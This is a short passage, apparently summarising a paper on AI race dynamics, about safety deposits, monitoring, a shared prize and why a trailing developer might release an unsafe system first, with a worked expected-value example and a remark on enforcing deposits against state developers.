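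A deposit may also fail to restrain a trailing developer that learns through monitoring that its rival is about to deploy. The developer may release an unsafe system first, which the paper calls a "breakout", because losing the deposit would be much less bad than permanent defeat. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. A developer that believes its own system is safer has a further reason to go first. If it thinks its system is 95 percent safe and its rival's is 90 percent safe, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10, going first is worth an extra 0.5 to it. That bonus grows with the size of the catastrophe, so an accident that frightens such a developer could make it hurry.

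Deposits also need an authority that can collect them. American regulators could demand one from Meta, and European regulators from Mistral, but no regulator could demand one from the government of the United States or China.
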